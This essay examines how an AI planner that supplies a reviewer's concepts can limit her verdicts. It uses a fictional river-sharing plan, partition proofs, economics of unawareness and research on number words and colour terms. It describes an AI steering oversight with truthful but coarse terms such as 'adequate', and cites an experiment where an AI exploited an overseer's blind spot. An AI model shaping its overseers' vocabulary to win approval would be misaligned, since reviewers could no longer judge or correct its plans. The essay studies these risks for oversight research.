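# How the concepts a learner is given limit the verdicts the learner can reach

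## A reviewer, a plan and a vocabulary supplied by the planner

People use concepts to judge plans. A town councillor voting on a road scheme considers traffic, cost, noise and safety, and could not weigh the noise without a concept of noise. The councillor and the engineer usually share these concepts because both learned them long before the scheme existed. When a planner knows far more than the reviewer and has to teach the reviewer new concepts before the plan makes sense, the planner supplies some of the concepts used to judge the planner's own work. Philosophers, psychologists and decision researchers have studied how concepts affect judgement, and the question has become practical now that people review plans written by artificial intelligence (AI).

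One exercise in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) is a simple form of the reviewer's task. Participants opened a plan that an AI agent had generated, were asked "Is this a good plan?" and edited the document without AI help. The instructions suggested fixing incorrect reasoning, adding missing steps or cutting irrelevant content. Readers can do those things only if they are familiar with the plan's terms.

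A more capable AI might arrive at its plan using distinctions that people have no words for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) want people and AI systems to coin words for each other's concepts, but they grant that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough each time. A reviewer with a large plan and a deadline will probably take the new word. It is less clear how often reviewers will need new words. Mathematicians who analysed an October 2026 AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result about prime numbers, found many familiar ideas combined in a way nobody had managed before. The AI-aided proof of the full Riemann hypothesis a few weeks later seemed completely different to the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest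 challenge*.

That second proof also shows a way round the difficulty, but a reviewer of a plan can't use it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude as roughly 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts that the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof a day after the announcement. Alpöge admitted to not yet being an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, so mathematicians could accept the proof before anyone had grasped its ideas. They still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the file was the real problem, a job described in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can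 understand why*. Reviewing a plan consists almost entirely of that kind of job, because no program can certify a plan as good until people have said what would make it good, and they have to say it in some vocabulary.

### Concepts, considerations and verdicts

A concept here is a way of grouping cases, along with the inferences and attitudes that come with the grouping. A gardener who has the concept "weed", for example, can tell weeds from other plants, expects an unfamiliar weed to spread, and already feels inclined to pull it up. A neighbour who classes the same plant as a "wildflower" has different expectations and leaves it alone.

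Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls them the building blocks of thoughts and sets out three rival views, on which they are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. On the abilities view, having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from everything else and to draw certain inferences about them. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, prefers mental representations, and gives the example of a person who thinks of something as a whale and so tends to infer that it is a mammal. Applying a concept can also prompt feelings and evaluations. Shea uses "concept" only for the representation itself and calls the accompanying information "conceptions". Using "concept" for both suits the study of judgement better, since a learner who picks up a word from a teacher will usually pick up some of the teacher's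 inferences and attitudes with it.

A vocabulary (technically, an "ontology") is the set of concepts somebody uses to describe a plan and its effects. Property listings, for example, use a small vocabulary that includes floor area, bedrooms, energy rating and distance to the station. The teacher is whoever supplies the vocabulary, and the learner is the person who adopts it and then judges the plan.

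A consideration is a fact about a plan that counts for or against it, and a verdict is the overall judgement, such as approval or rejection. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, and whether to tell it depends on whether either reason outweighs or otherwise defeats the other. The image of weighing has limits. Some philosophers hold that reasons do not simply add up, that their force varies with the context, or that certain reasons cannot be compared.

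The same entry separates what the facts favour from what a person's beliefs make it reasonable to do. It uses an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson in which, through a freak coincidence, flipping the light switch in your house will cause a flash next door that badly burns your neighbour. That fact seems to count heavily against flipping the switch, but you have no way of knowing it. A reviewer can be in a similar position without any freak coincidence if a consideration never reaches her in a form she recognises. She may then reason well from what she has and still approve a plan that the facts count against.

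### The river plan

In this fictitious example, three districts draw their water from one river and ask an AI to plan how to share it. The AI proposes to set the river's valves itself, using its own forecasts. A reviewer must approve or reject the plan on the districts' behalf, and ten considerations matter to the decision.

| Consideration | Effect of the plan | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Average supply | The districts together get more water in an average year | For |
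| Running cost | The system costs less to run | For |
| Forecast accuracy | Forecasts of the available water improve | For |
| Distribution of shortages | Shortages fall on one district | Against |
| Reversibility | The districts would find the plan hard to reverse | Against |
| Control | The AI must keep control of the valves | Against |
| Wetland | A wetland disappears | Against |
| Farmers' rights | The plan overrides farmers' existing rights | Against |
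| Rare droughts | The plan fails in rare droughts | Against |
| Local skill | Local operators lose their skill | Against |

The plan may still be good even though seven considerations count against it and only three count for it, because some matter more than others. A person who had all ten in view could reasonably approve the plan because the districts badly need the water, or reject it over the valves alone. But an AI that explains the plan in terms of supply, cost and forecasts has given the reviewer words for only three of the ten things an informed reviewer would think about.

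### Four kinds of influence

An AI could sway this reviewer by stating a falsehood, for instance that the wetland will survive. It could leave the wetland out of its account. It could describe the same facts differently, telling her that the plan works in nineteen years out of twenty rather than that it fails in one. Or it could supply the concepts she will use to describe the wetland, the droughts and any other fact about the river, including facts she has yet to discover. This last kind of influence is the subject here.

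Suppose the AI teaches her to ask whether a season was "adequate", a term it has coined for any season in which total deliveries along the river match total demand. The definition is accurate and the term is useful, because she can compare seasons in a minute instead of reading pages of tables. She then looks through the records of a trial season on her own initiative and finds that one district went short while the other two received more than they needed. Nobody hid these records from her. But she has learned to ask whether a season was adequate, and by the AI's definition it was. She still knows the words "went short" and may well use them. Only evidence about actual learners can show how far a new term crowds out the old ones in practice.

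The usual remedies do little about the word "adequate". A fact-checker can catch the lie about the wetland, and a second source can fill in what the AI left out. The reviewer can correct the flattering description of the droughts herself, since anyone who understands "works in nineteen years out of twenty" can work out that it fails in one. But with "adequate", every statement is true and every record is already open to her. She lacks a second vocabulary, equally suited to the technical detail, in which to look at the season again.

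In practice the four kinds of influence mix. A teacher who defines "adequate" without mentioning that a total doesn't show how the shares are divided has arguably omitted a fact, and every description uses some concept. Distinguishing them is still useful, because a rule that banned lies and required full disclosure of the facts would leave the AI free to teach whatever terms it chose.

People sometimes choose concepts for their effects, and philosophers call the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering" (surveyed in Cappelen and Plunkett, 2018, *A Guided Tour of Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*). But an honest AI planner could produce a slanted vocabulary without intending to. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that optimises for one or more concepts.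 If plans are like that, an AI that sincerely explains its reasoning will teach the concepts it optimised for, and the plan will look best when judged by those concepts.

### What new concepts make possible

A wary reviewer might refuse to use the AI's terms and judge the plan in words she already knew. That also has drawbacks, and a case from the 1970s shows how serious they can be.

In 1974 Carmita Wood left her job as an administrative assistant at a Cornell physics laboratory because a professor there kept touching her. She applied to the New York Department of Labor for unemployment benefits, which people who had quit could get only if they had a good reason. When an official asked for hers, she managed to say only that it was personal. The official turned her down, and her appeal failed. In 1975 she took her story to a feminist group whose members had all been through something similar.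 They planned a public meeting about the behaviour and, needing a name for it in their advertising, settled on "sexual harassment".

Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, retells the case, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker made the central example of "hermeneutical injustice". Fricker means the wrong that people suffer when they cannot make an important experience intelligible, in large part because their group has had too little say in how society interprets such things. On Fricker's account, Wood had other concepts, such as being made to feel uncomfortable, but they fitted badly, and she could not make full sense of the experience herself. Critics doubt that last claim because Wood knew enough to seek out a feminist group, so Clanchy keeps to the exchange with the official, who matters more for the theory of reviewing anyway. The official had a file, a rule and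 the authority to decide, but no concept under which what had happened to Wood would stand out as a good reason for quitting. Without that concept the claim hardly got a hearing, though nobody can know whether it would have succeeded a few years later.

The women who supplied that concept were describing their own experience, but in the river case the concept comes from the party whose plan is under review. The nearest real parallel is a chess lesson from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept as concepts the patterns that carried information absent from human games and that a second AI could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's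 preferred lines for them, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters improved, with scores rising from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. In one early puzzle, a grandmaster had developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board to lure a pawn forward, then dropped it back to that same square, which left the opponent with a lasting weakness. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained in ordinary chess terms what it achieved. This player had found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson, and found it in two of four afterwards.

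Each player saw only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. The first and last sets may also have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines. Still, the players' comments strongly suggest that they learned something, and the researchers' argument that people can learn such concepts seems sound.

The study counted only AlphaZero's own move as correct, which matters more for the reviewer of a plan. A grandmaster who fully understood the concept but thought another move was better would have scored nothing for that puzzle. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose something else. The researchers attributed this to overthinking and the pull of familiar strategies, but independent judgement would have produced the same scores. This marking scheme is defensible in chess, because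 AlphaZero wins games whatever anyone thinks of its concepts. A river plan has no comparable measure of success, or at least none that three districts with different interests would all accept.

Teaching can therefore produce agreement in two ways. The new concepts may let the reviewer understand for the first time what the plan would do, or they may lead her to overlook the seven considerations against it. In both cases she ends up fluent in the AI's terms and inclined to approve.

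This raises two questions. The first is whether the AI can settle the verdict by choosing which concepts to teach her, when everything it tells her is true and she can look up any fact she asks for. To settle the verdict, and not just influence it, the AI would have to be able to pick one accurate vocabulary that leads this reviewer to approve the plan and another that leads her to reject it. The second question is whether, if the AI can do this, an observer who watches the lessons and reads the verdict could tell that it had.

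## Differences that a vocabulary cannot express

A vocabulary limits verdicts most severely when it gives two plans the same description but only one deserves approval. A reviewer who has only the description must then treat both plans alike, however carefully she reasons. The proof requires no assumptions about human psychology.

### Plans that share a description

All possible plans for the river can be sorted into cells, with plans that a vocabulary describes the same way going into the same cell. If the vocabulary has only two terms, "raises supply" and "lowers cost", and each term either fits a plan or doesn't, there are four cells and every plan falls into exactly one. Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition. The vocabulary can express a difference between two plans if they fall into different cells.

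If the verdict v(x) on a plan x depends only on the plan's description d(x), then v(x) = f(d(x)) for some rule f.

1. If plans x and y are in the same cell, then d(x) = d(y).
2. Therefore v(x) = f(d(x)) = f(d(y)) = v(y).

The two plans will get the same verdict whatever rule f the reviewer uses, however she weighs supply against cost and however long she thinks about it. Renaming the cells doesn't help, because two vocabularies with the same cells under different names translate into each other and leave out the same differences.

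The economist Amartya Sen studied moral principles in much the same way. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats principles for judging social welfare as ways of excluding some kinds of information, so that this information can't change the judgement. Under a rule that ranks policies by total income, for instance, taking a thousand pounds from a poor family and giving it to a rich one doesn't count against a policy. Sen (1986), in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, extends the analysis to every principle of choice and observes that people usually leave these exclusions unstated. A vocabulary can exclude information earlier, before the reviewer has settled on any principle.

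*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a similar structure to model a person who rates an AI's behaviour. The rater has a list of features, and every behaviour has each feature to some degree. The rating is the sum of those degrees, weighted by how much the rater likes each feature. Two behaviours with the same degrees on every listed feature are therefore equally good by the rater's standards, even if they differ in other ways.

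### What a missing distinction costs

Suppose the river plan comes in two versions with the same total supply and the same cost. The fair version spreads shortages over the three districts, and the unfair version puts them all on one. The two versions have the same description in a vocabulary that covers only supply and cost. Suppose also that approving the fair version is worth +6 to the districts taken together, approving the unfair version is worth −10, and rejecting either is worth 0.

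If the reviewer thinks the fair version is 80 percent likely, approving anything that fits this description is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.8 on average. Rejection is worth 0, so she sensibly approves, which also lets the unfair version through. If she could tell the versions apart, she would approve only the fair one, and the average would rise to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. Without the distinction, the districts are worse off by 2 on average, because they lose 10 one time in five.

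She doesn't really need a probability for a difference she can't describe. Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, points out that a decision maker in her position only has to know each option's average value across the cases she can't tell apart. If plans with this description have turned out to be worth 2.8 on average, she has the same reason to approve.

A coarse vocabulary can also lead her to reject. With these payoffs, she approves only if the fair version is more than 62.5 percent likely. At 50 percent, approving both versions would be worth −2, so she rejects both and misses the 3 she could have gained by approving only the fair one.

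### When the planner picks the version

The figure of 80 percent would be reasonable if something like chance decided which version she gets, but the AI decides. If it judges its plans by supply and cost, and the valves are even slightly easier to run when one district absorbs every shortage, it will propose the unfair version every time, without any ill will towards that district. The reviewer will then get −10 instead of the expected 2.8.

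Lang and Forré mention a similar result from a training experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The simulated overseer couldn't see whether the AI had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the AI learned to go to the ghost.

| What the reviewer does | Value if the fair version is 80% likely | Value if the planner prefers the unfair version |
|---|---|---|
| Approves both | 2.8 | −10 |
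| Rejects both | 0 | 0 |
| Approves only the fair version | 4.8 | 6 |

The 6 in the last row assumes that the planner knows the reviewer's policy and prefers approval of the fair version to getting nothing. Learning the distinction then gains the reviewer far more than it did when the version was left to chance. A trusting reviewer gains 16, and a suspicious one, who would otherwise reject everything, gains 6.

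Would a planner with its own preferences teach her the distinction? Piermont has an example in which an investor hires a broker and must choose among three assets. The exchange rate will be favourable or unfavourable with equal probability, but the investor can't write a contract that depends on it. The best single asset gives the investor 3 on average and the broker 2. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would choose a different asset for each case and get 5, while the broker's payoff would fall to 1. So the broker says nothing, even though another contract would give the investor 4 and the broker 3. (Piermont's draft of March 2024 prints a different contract at this point, apparently by mistake, since on the paper's own payoffs it would leave the investor with only 2.)

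Piermont's remedy is for the investor to commit to the first contract and replace it only with one that the broker accepts, so that the broker risks nothing by explaining. Piermont proves that any scheme that gets an expert to reveal everything is equivalent to one of this kind, so full disclosure cannot be guaranteed without such a commitment. That would be a lot to ask in the river case, where the reviewer would have to promise to approve whatever fits the old description, even the unfair version, unless the AI agreed to a change. Piermont doubts that a politician could credibly give a scientific adviser such a veto.

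But an expert sometimes benefits from speaking up. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) models a buyer who hires a contractor without having thought of every cost level the contractor might face. If she has overlooked only high costs, contractors who face them tell her, because otherwise she would offer them too little to accept. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her, because she would then want to pay less. By the same logic, an AI with a fair plan has some reason to teach the reviewer to ask about fairness, and an AI with an unfair plan has none. A reviewer who doesn't know that fairness is something to ask about can't treat the AI's silence on it as a warning.

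### Being uncertain and being unaware

A reviewer who wonders which district will face shortages is uncertain. If it has never occurred to her that somebody must bear them, she is unaware. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than of information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. They mean that she didn't foresee such a disease. If asked what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

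Economists usually represent uncertainty with a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be, and a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues proved that such a model has no room for unawareness as they understand it. They assume three things about a person who is unaware of a possibility:

- she doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that she doesn't know it;
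- she can't know that she is unaware of that particular possibility;
- she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the reviewer is unaware that shortages could fall on one district. By the third assumption, she is also unaware of her own unawareness. The first assumption then implies that she doesn't know the statement "she doesn't know that she is unaware of this possibility" is true. But by the second assumption, that statement is true in every state. Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state, so she does know it. Because of this contradiction, nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. If the model assumes only that people know the obvious logical truths about whatever they are aware of, then anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

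Dekel and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the states serving as both the analyst's complete description of the world and the person's own picture of it. Anything she is unaware of should be neither true nor false in her picture. Not everyone accepts the result. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary states can represent two of them. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, avoids the impossibility by slightly weakening one of the axioms. The partition proof holds regardless, because it assumes nothing about awareness.

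*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single list of states with many lists, some richer than others. If the richest list covers three yes-or-no questions about the river, such as whether supply rises, whether cost falls and whether one district takes all the shortages, it has eight states, one for each combination of answers. Deleting the third question merges these states in pairs and leaves four. In the shorter list, "one district takes all the shortages" is neither true nor false, and a reviewer who thinks in those four states never considers whether one does. The AI can use the list of eight and still represent her as using the list of four.

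Each side may have concepts the other lacks. In the paper's main example, the owner of a firm knows that a lawsuit may reduce its value but has never thought of a certain innovation, while a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Only someone with both vocabularies can express "a lawsuit or an innovation". Similarly, the reviewer might know of a farmer's customary right for which the AI has no term.

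The difference between uncertainty and unawareness matters when an expert says nothing. A buyer who knows that a seller could prove a product's quality will take silence as a bad sign. Sellers with anything better than the worst product therefore disclose its quality, and buyers learn the quality of every product. Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested whether this breaks down when the buyer has never heard of the relevant attribute. Participants traded a good of varying quality for fifteen rounds, and in the sixteenth the good acquired a second attribute. In some sessions both sides learned of it, and in others only the seller did. For one kind of good, the best purchase was a single unit, but a buyer unaware of the second attribute would buy two, which reduced the buyer's payoff from 14 to 8 and doubled the seller's income.

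Full disclosure was rarer in the sessions with unaware buyers, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only marginally significant in the 2017 draft. Li and Schipper's (2025) version also finds results consistent with the theory, but attributes them to buyers who became confused when sellers naively mentioned the new attribute. These results are weak evidence that sellers exploit unawareness, but they do suggest that mentioning a new consideration just before a decision may not help much.

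A reviewer can also suspect that something is missing without knowing what. Dekel and colleagues allow for this, and *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) mentions later models that include beliefs about becoming aware of something new. Such a reviewer could require a larger expected benefit before approving anything, but would have little basis for deciding how much larger.

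### What to believe about a new possibility

Suppose somebody does teach her to ask how the plan distributes shortages. She can't use ordinary Bayesian updating to work out what to believe next, because it works by ruling out possibilities and she has just gained some. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities should stay the same. If she thought the plan three times as likely to lower costs as not to, she should still think so after learning that either outcome could come with shortages shared fairly or unfairly.

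The rule doesn't determine how likely fair sharing is. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's first beliefs either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the reviewer, who has no experience with the new concept and may adopt the number her teacher suggests. If she can't check which version she has been sent, and the AI persuades her that 95 percent of such plans are fair, she will value approval at 5.2.

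Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, work out what else a learner needs. Suppose she discovers that a familiar action can have an outcome she had thought impossible, and learns that its probability is 10 percent. If this outcome is independent of how her other options turn out, each old possibility keeps 90 percent of its probability, and the remaining 10 percent is divided among the new possibilities in the old proportions. Without independence, she must also know the correlations. Unfair sharing presumably matters most in droughts, so she would need to know these correlations too, and would probably have to ask the AI for them. Chakravarty and colleagues cite one experiment consistent with reverse Bayesianism and one critique, according to which the theory doesn't make unique predictions about observable choices when the consequences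 are new.

*Reverse Bayesianism* also leaves out what a person can learn from the fact that she has become aware of something new. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) notes that becoming aware is often informative in itself. If a rival engineer tells the reviewer that one district might take all the shortages, she learns something about the river and also that the AI never mentioned this possibility. She might reasonably become less confident in the AI's cost estimates.

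### Old words and new combinations

One objection is that the reviewer keeps her old words, such as "district", "short" and "fair", when she learns the AI's terms.

The partition model supports the objection. Let e(x) be the description of plan x in her old vocabulary. Her full description of x is now the pair d(x) and e(x), so two plans share a full description only if they have the same description in both vocabularies. A new vocabulary can therefore split the old cells but cannot merge them, which means that teaching someone a concept cannot by itself stop her from expressing a difference she could express before.

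A reviewer can also combine the words she has. Schipper describes a common assumption in this literature, that a person who is aware of every basic proposition is aware of everything built from them. On this assumption, a reviewer who can think "this district is short of water" about each of the three districts can also think that only one of them is short of water. Schipper wonders whether this assumes too much, because people sometimes fail to connect their thoughts. Even a doctor in 1948 had words such as "virus" and "immunity" with which to describe something like AIDS. Whether people tend to miss a thought when they lack a ready-made word for it is a question for psychology.

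The terms "raises supply" and "lowers cost" sort plans into four cells. Using "and", "or" and "not", a person can combine these terms into sixteen different categories, counting the one that covers every plan and the one that covers none. Each category consists of whole cells, so even a longer sentence built from the same two terms cannot separate plans in the same cell. The reviewer can tell the two versions of the plan apart only if she already has another basic term that separates them. "Short of water" is such a term, provided she can find out where it applies.

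### When exclusion still bites

Suppose three districts each need 100 units of water. In one season each gets 100, and in another two get 130 and the third gets 40. If the AI reports only the total, both seasons appear as 300 units against a demand of 300, or as "adequate". The reviewer's old words still let her ask who went short, but she cannot work this out from the total, because the facts reached her already coded in the new terms. She could find the answer in the district records, if anyone kept them.

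Sometimes the reviewer knows who goes short, but the decision still can't reflect it. She may have to report to a board on a form with boxes only for supply and cost, or apply a rule that any scheme meeting two targets must pass. Piermont observes that the law or the available technology, as well as the parties' language, may prevent a contract from depending on something. In such cases the relevant vocabulary is the form's, and the proof applies to the board's decision however much the reviewer understands.

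Approval can also cover a description instead of a particular plan. If the districts authorise the AI to run the valves in any way that delivers a stated supply at a stated cost, they allow both the fair version and the unfair one. The AI can then switch from the fair version to the unfair one in the third year without breaking the agreement, and the reviewer's careful study of the fair version would not protect anyone.

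Finally, she may have the right word and all the facts and still be unable to apply it. Lang and Forré distinguish a rater who sees only part of what an AI did from one who sees everything but can't work out which features it has. In an early experiment they recall, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Those people knew what "grasping" meant, but the videos didn't let them tell the two cases apart. The second problem is more likely with the river. A plan that sets a valve every ten minutes for twenty years contains about a million settings for that valve alone. A reviewer who wants to know whether the whole plan is fair may have to ask the AI, which could well answer by its own definition of "fair".

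## Unsayable, unthinkable and unlikely to come to mind

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the government is replacing English with Newspeak, a language with so few words that disloyal thoughts will become impossible to think. A Newspeak speaker can say that a dog is free from lice but has no word for political freedom. People make milder claims of this kind about real vocabularies, especially professional jargon. Some mean, as Orwell did, that a person who has only that vocabulary cannot form a certain thought at all. Others mean that she can form it but can't say it with authority, because her listeners will stop taking her seriously. Others mean only that she could think it but seldom does, because her usual words don't bring it to mind.

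A reviewer of the river plan who could not conceive of shortages falling on one district would need to learn a concept. If she could conceive of it but the engineers dismissed her question as amateurish, she would need a different audience rather than a lesson. If she had merely forgotten the question, a reminder would be enough. The partition model describes what a vocabulary can express, not what a person using it will think or dare to say, so it can't be used to judge which of these cases is likely.

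### Counting without number words

Linguistic determinism is the claim that language fixes which thoughts people can form. *Linguistic Relativity* (Wolff and Holmes, 2010) traces it to the amateur linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. A good test of the claim needs people whose language lacks words for something basic. The Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon, have no number words beyond three terms that early visitors translated as "one", "two" and "many".

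*Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) reports tests on seven Pirahã adults, four of whom supplied most of the data. Gordon laid out a row of batteries or a cluster of nuts and asked the participant to put down the same number of batteries. When the two rows lay side by side, participants were right about three-quarters of the time, even with the largest sets. In harder versions, such as matching a row that pointed away from them, accuracy on large sets fell towards zero.

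Their average answers were close to the right number, which suggests they weren't answering at random. Their errors grew in proportion to the size of the set, much as college students' errors do when they estimate a quantity. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent exact quantities, even of four or five, and called this a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism.

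In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) gave fourteen Pirahã adults similar tests with spools of thread and balloons, and the adults scored almost perfectly on the side-by-side task. The researchers suspect that Gordon's scores were lower because his batteries had rolled about on an uneven surface. People who match eight spools with exactly eight balloons seem to understand that two quantities can be exactly equal. But the same adults did badly when they had to remember the row or rotate it mentally. Frank and colleagues therefore call number words a "cognitive technology", a tool for carrying an exact quantity from one time or place to another.

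They also showed how far the language is from having numbers. When they added spools one at a time, every speaker used the word *hói* for a single spool. When they started from ten and took spools away, some speakers used it for as many as six. The word apparently means something like "few".

Then Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, described a third round of tests, with the same materials and fourteen other Pirahã adults.

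| Matching task | Correct trials, Frank and colleagues | Correct trials, Everett |
|---|---|---|
| Rows side by side | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Rows at right angles | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Row hidden before the answer | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |

Everett's preferred explanation for the one large difference is that Keren Madora, a linguist who had lived in the village Frank's team visited, had taught people there to count with newly coined number words. Frank's team didn't know this. Everett is unsure of the explanation, and one difficulty is that villagers answered with the three old terms when the team asked how many spools they saw. Madora had also given them a good deal of practice at recognising quantities, which might have helped whether or not they retained the new words.

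Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), in *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, found that English speakers who are kept from counting match quantities much as the Pirahã do. English speakers know what "exactly seven" means, so the low scores on the memory tasks don't show that the Pirahã lack the concept of an exact number.

More recent work gives number words a larger role. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested thirty Tsimane' adults in Bolivia, some of whom could count much further than others. Each person switched from exact matching to estimation at or before the highest number they could count to. Pitt and colleagues conclude that language makes exact concepts of large numbers possible, not just easier to use. The study avoids comparing different cultures, but participants who could count further had probably also had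 more practice with numbers.

Some evidence, however, suggests that people can work with exact numbers without having words for them. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* (2022) describes a study in which Aboriginal Australian children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. The Aboriginal children used the spatial arrangement of the objects where the Melbourne children used words. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested twelve speakers of Awetý, which has exactly twenty number words. The speakers were accurate up to twenty, but the researchers didn't test larger quantities, where the lack of words might have mattered.

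Together, these studies support a modest version of determinism. Without a list of number words or some substitute for it, people struggle to keep "exactly thirteen" in mind long enough to use it. A reviewer may likewise be unable to track a complicated pattern of shortages until somebody gives her a term for it. But learning a new word didn't make anyone in these experiments unable to think something they could think before.

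### Two words for blue

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter shades and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed people three blue squares and asked which of the bottom two matched the one on top. They analysed the responses of 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers.

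When the two shades were close, Russian speakers were on average 124 milliseconds faster if the shades had different Russian names (1,164 milliseconds) than if they shared one (1,288 milliseconds). English speakers showed no reliable difference. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they silently rehearsed a string of digits, which occupies inner speech, but remained when they had to remember a pattern of squares. Winawer and colleagues inferred that Russian speakers were naming the colours as they looked at them.

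That finding has not held up well. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, point out that dark shades are harder to tell apart and that the Russian speakers in the 2007 study were slower overall. Slow responders tend to show larger differences between easy and hard trials. Since the pairs that shared a name included the darkest ones, the darkness of the shades, rather than language, could explain the result.

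Martinovic and colleagues repeated the task with forty trials for each pair of colours instead of four, and found no advantage at the boundary between the two blues. Their equipment couldn't show five of the original twenty colours, and most of their Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states. But a second experiment, with people in Moscow who had grown up speaking only Russian, gave the same result. The Moscow group did respond faster across the boundary between *goluboy* and green, so the method could detect such an advantage.

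Brain recordings have not strengthened the case for the effect. An earlier study of Greek speakers, who also have two basic words for blue, had found an unusually strong early brain response to a switch between light and dark blue. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) didn't find it in a close replication with 27 Russian speakers, reported in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception*. In their further experiments, the response depended on contrast, especially in brightness, not on colour names. These recordings cover roughly the first fifth of a second, during a task that doesn't call for colour words, so language could still matter later or in other tasks.

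Even the original result did not support determinism. English speakers chose the right square about 96 percent of the time and, when asked to divide the shades into light and dark, put the boundary almost exactly where Russian speakers did. Winawer and colleagues claimed only that Russian speakers can't avoid making a distinction that English speakers can ignore. At most, then, the result would show that vocabulary makes some distinctions come to mind more readily, and it is now weak evidence even for that.

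### A year among nuclear strategists

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes how Carol Cohn learned a vocabulary from the people whose plans she wanted to judge. A college teacher critical of nuclear policy, she attended a summer workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984 and then spent a year among the strategists as a participant observer. Cohn learned that "collateral damage" meant dead civilians and that a "countervalue" attack was an attack on cities.

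The strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded when she asked questions in plain English, however well informed the questions were. They answered her when she used their terms, but then she could no longer ask what she had come to ask. Their closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance in the numbers and types of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist and was no longer taken seriously as an expert.

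In one argument that Cohn discusses, the strategists' terms left out people. Suppose two countries have missiles with one warhead each, and destroying an enemy missile in its silo takes about two warheads. The country that strikes first ends up "worse off" because it uses more missiles than it destroys. If each side began with 1,000 missiles and the attacker fired them all, the attacker would have none left and its victim would have 500, but the victim would also have suffered a thousand nuclear explosions. Cohn could make sense of the conclusion only by realising that "worse off" referred solely to the remaining weapons.

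So far this is a case of the unsayable. The strategists would have understood the word "peace", but they took Cohn less seriously when she used it. She also found that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking about the people they would kill, even though she had expected sanitised language and had resolved to keep the victims in mind.

Cohn's account shows that this can happen even to a wary critic, but not how often it happens or whether the vocabulary caused it. She was also spending her days with strategists, enjoying her growing fluency and being treated with more respect as it grew, and any of these might have drawn her attention away from the victims. Nobody recorded what she thought about before and after, or compared her with a newcomer who spent the same year there speaking plain English.

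Cohn says that it was impossible to express her concerns in the strategists' language. That may be true of the jargon alone, but she could still use ordinary English, and she used it to publish the questions she had been unable to raise. She also doubted that the jargon decided policy, and suspected that it more often justified decisions made for other reasons. If she was right, a richer vocabulary might have changed the discussion without changing the policy.

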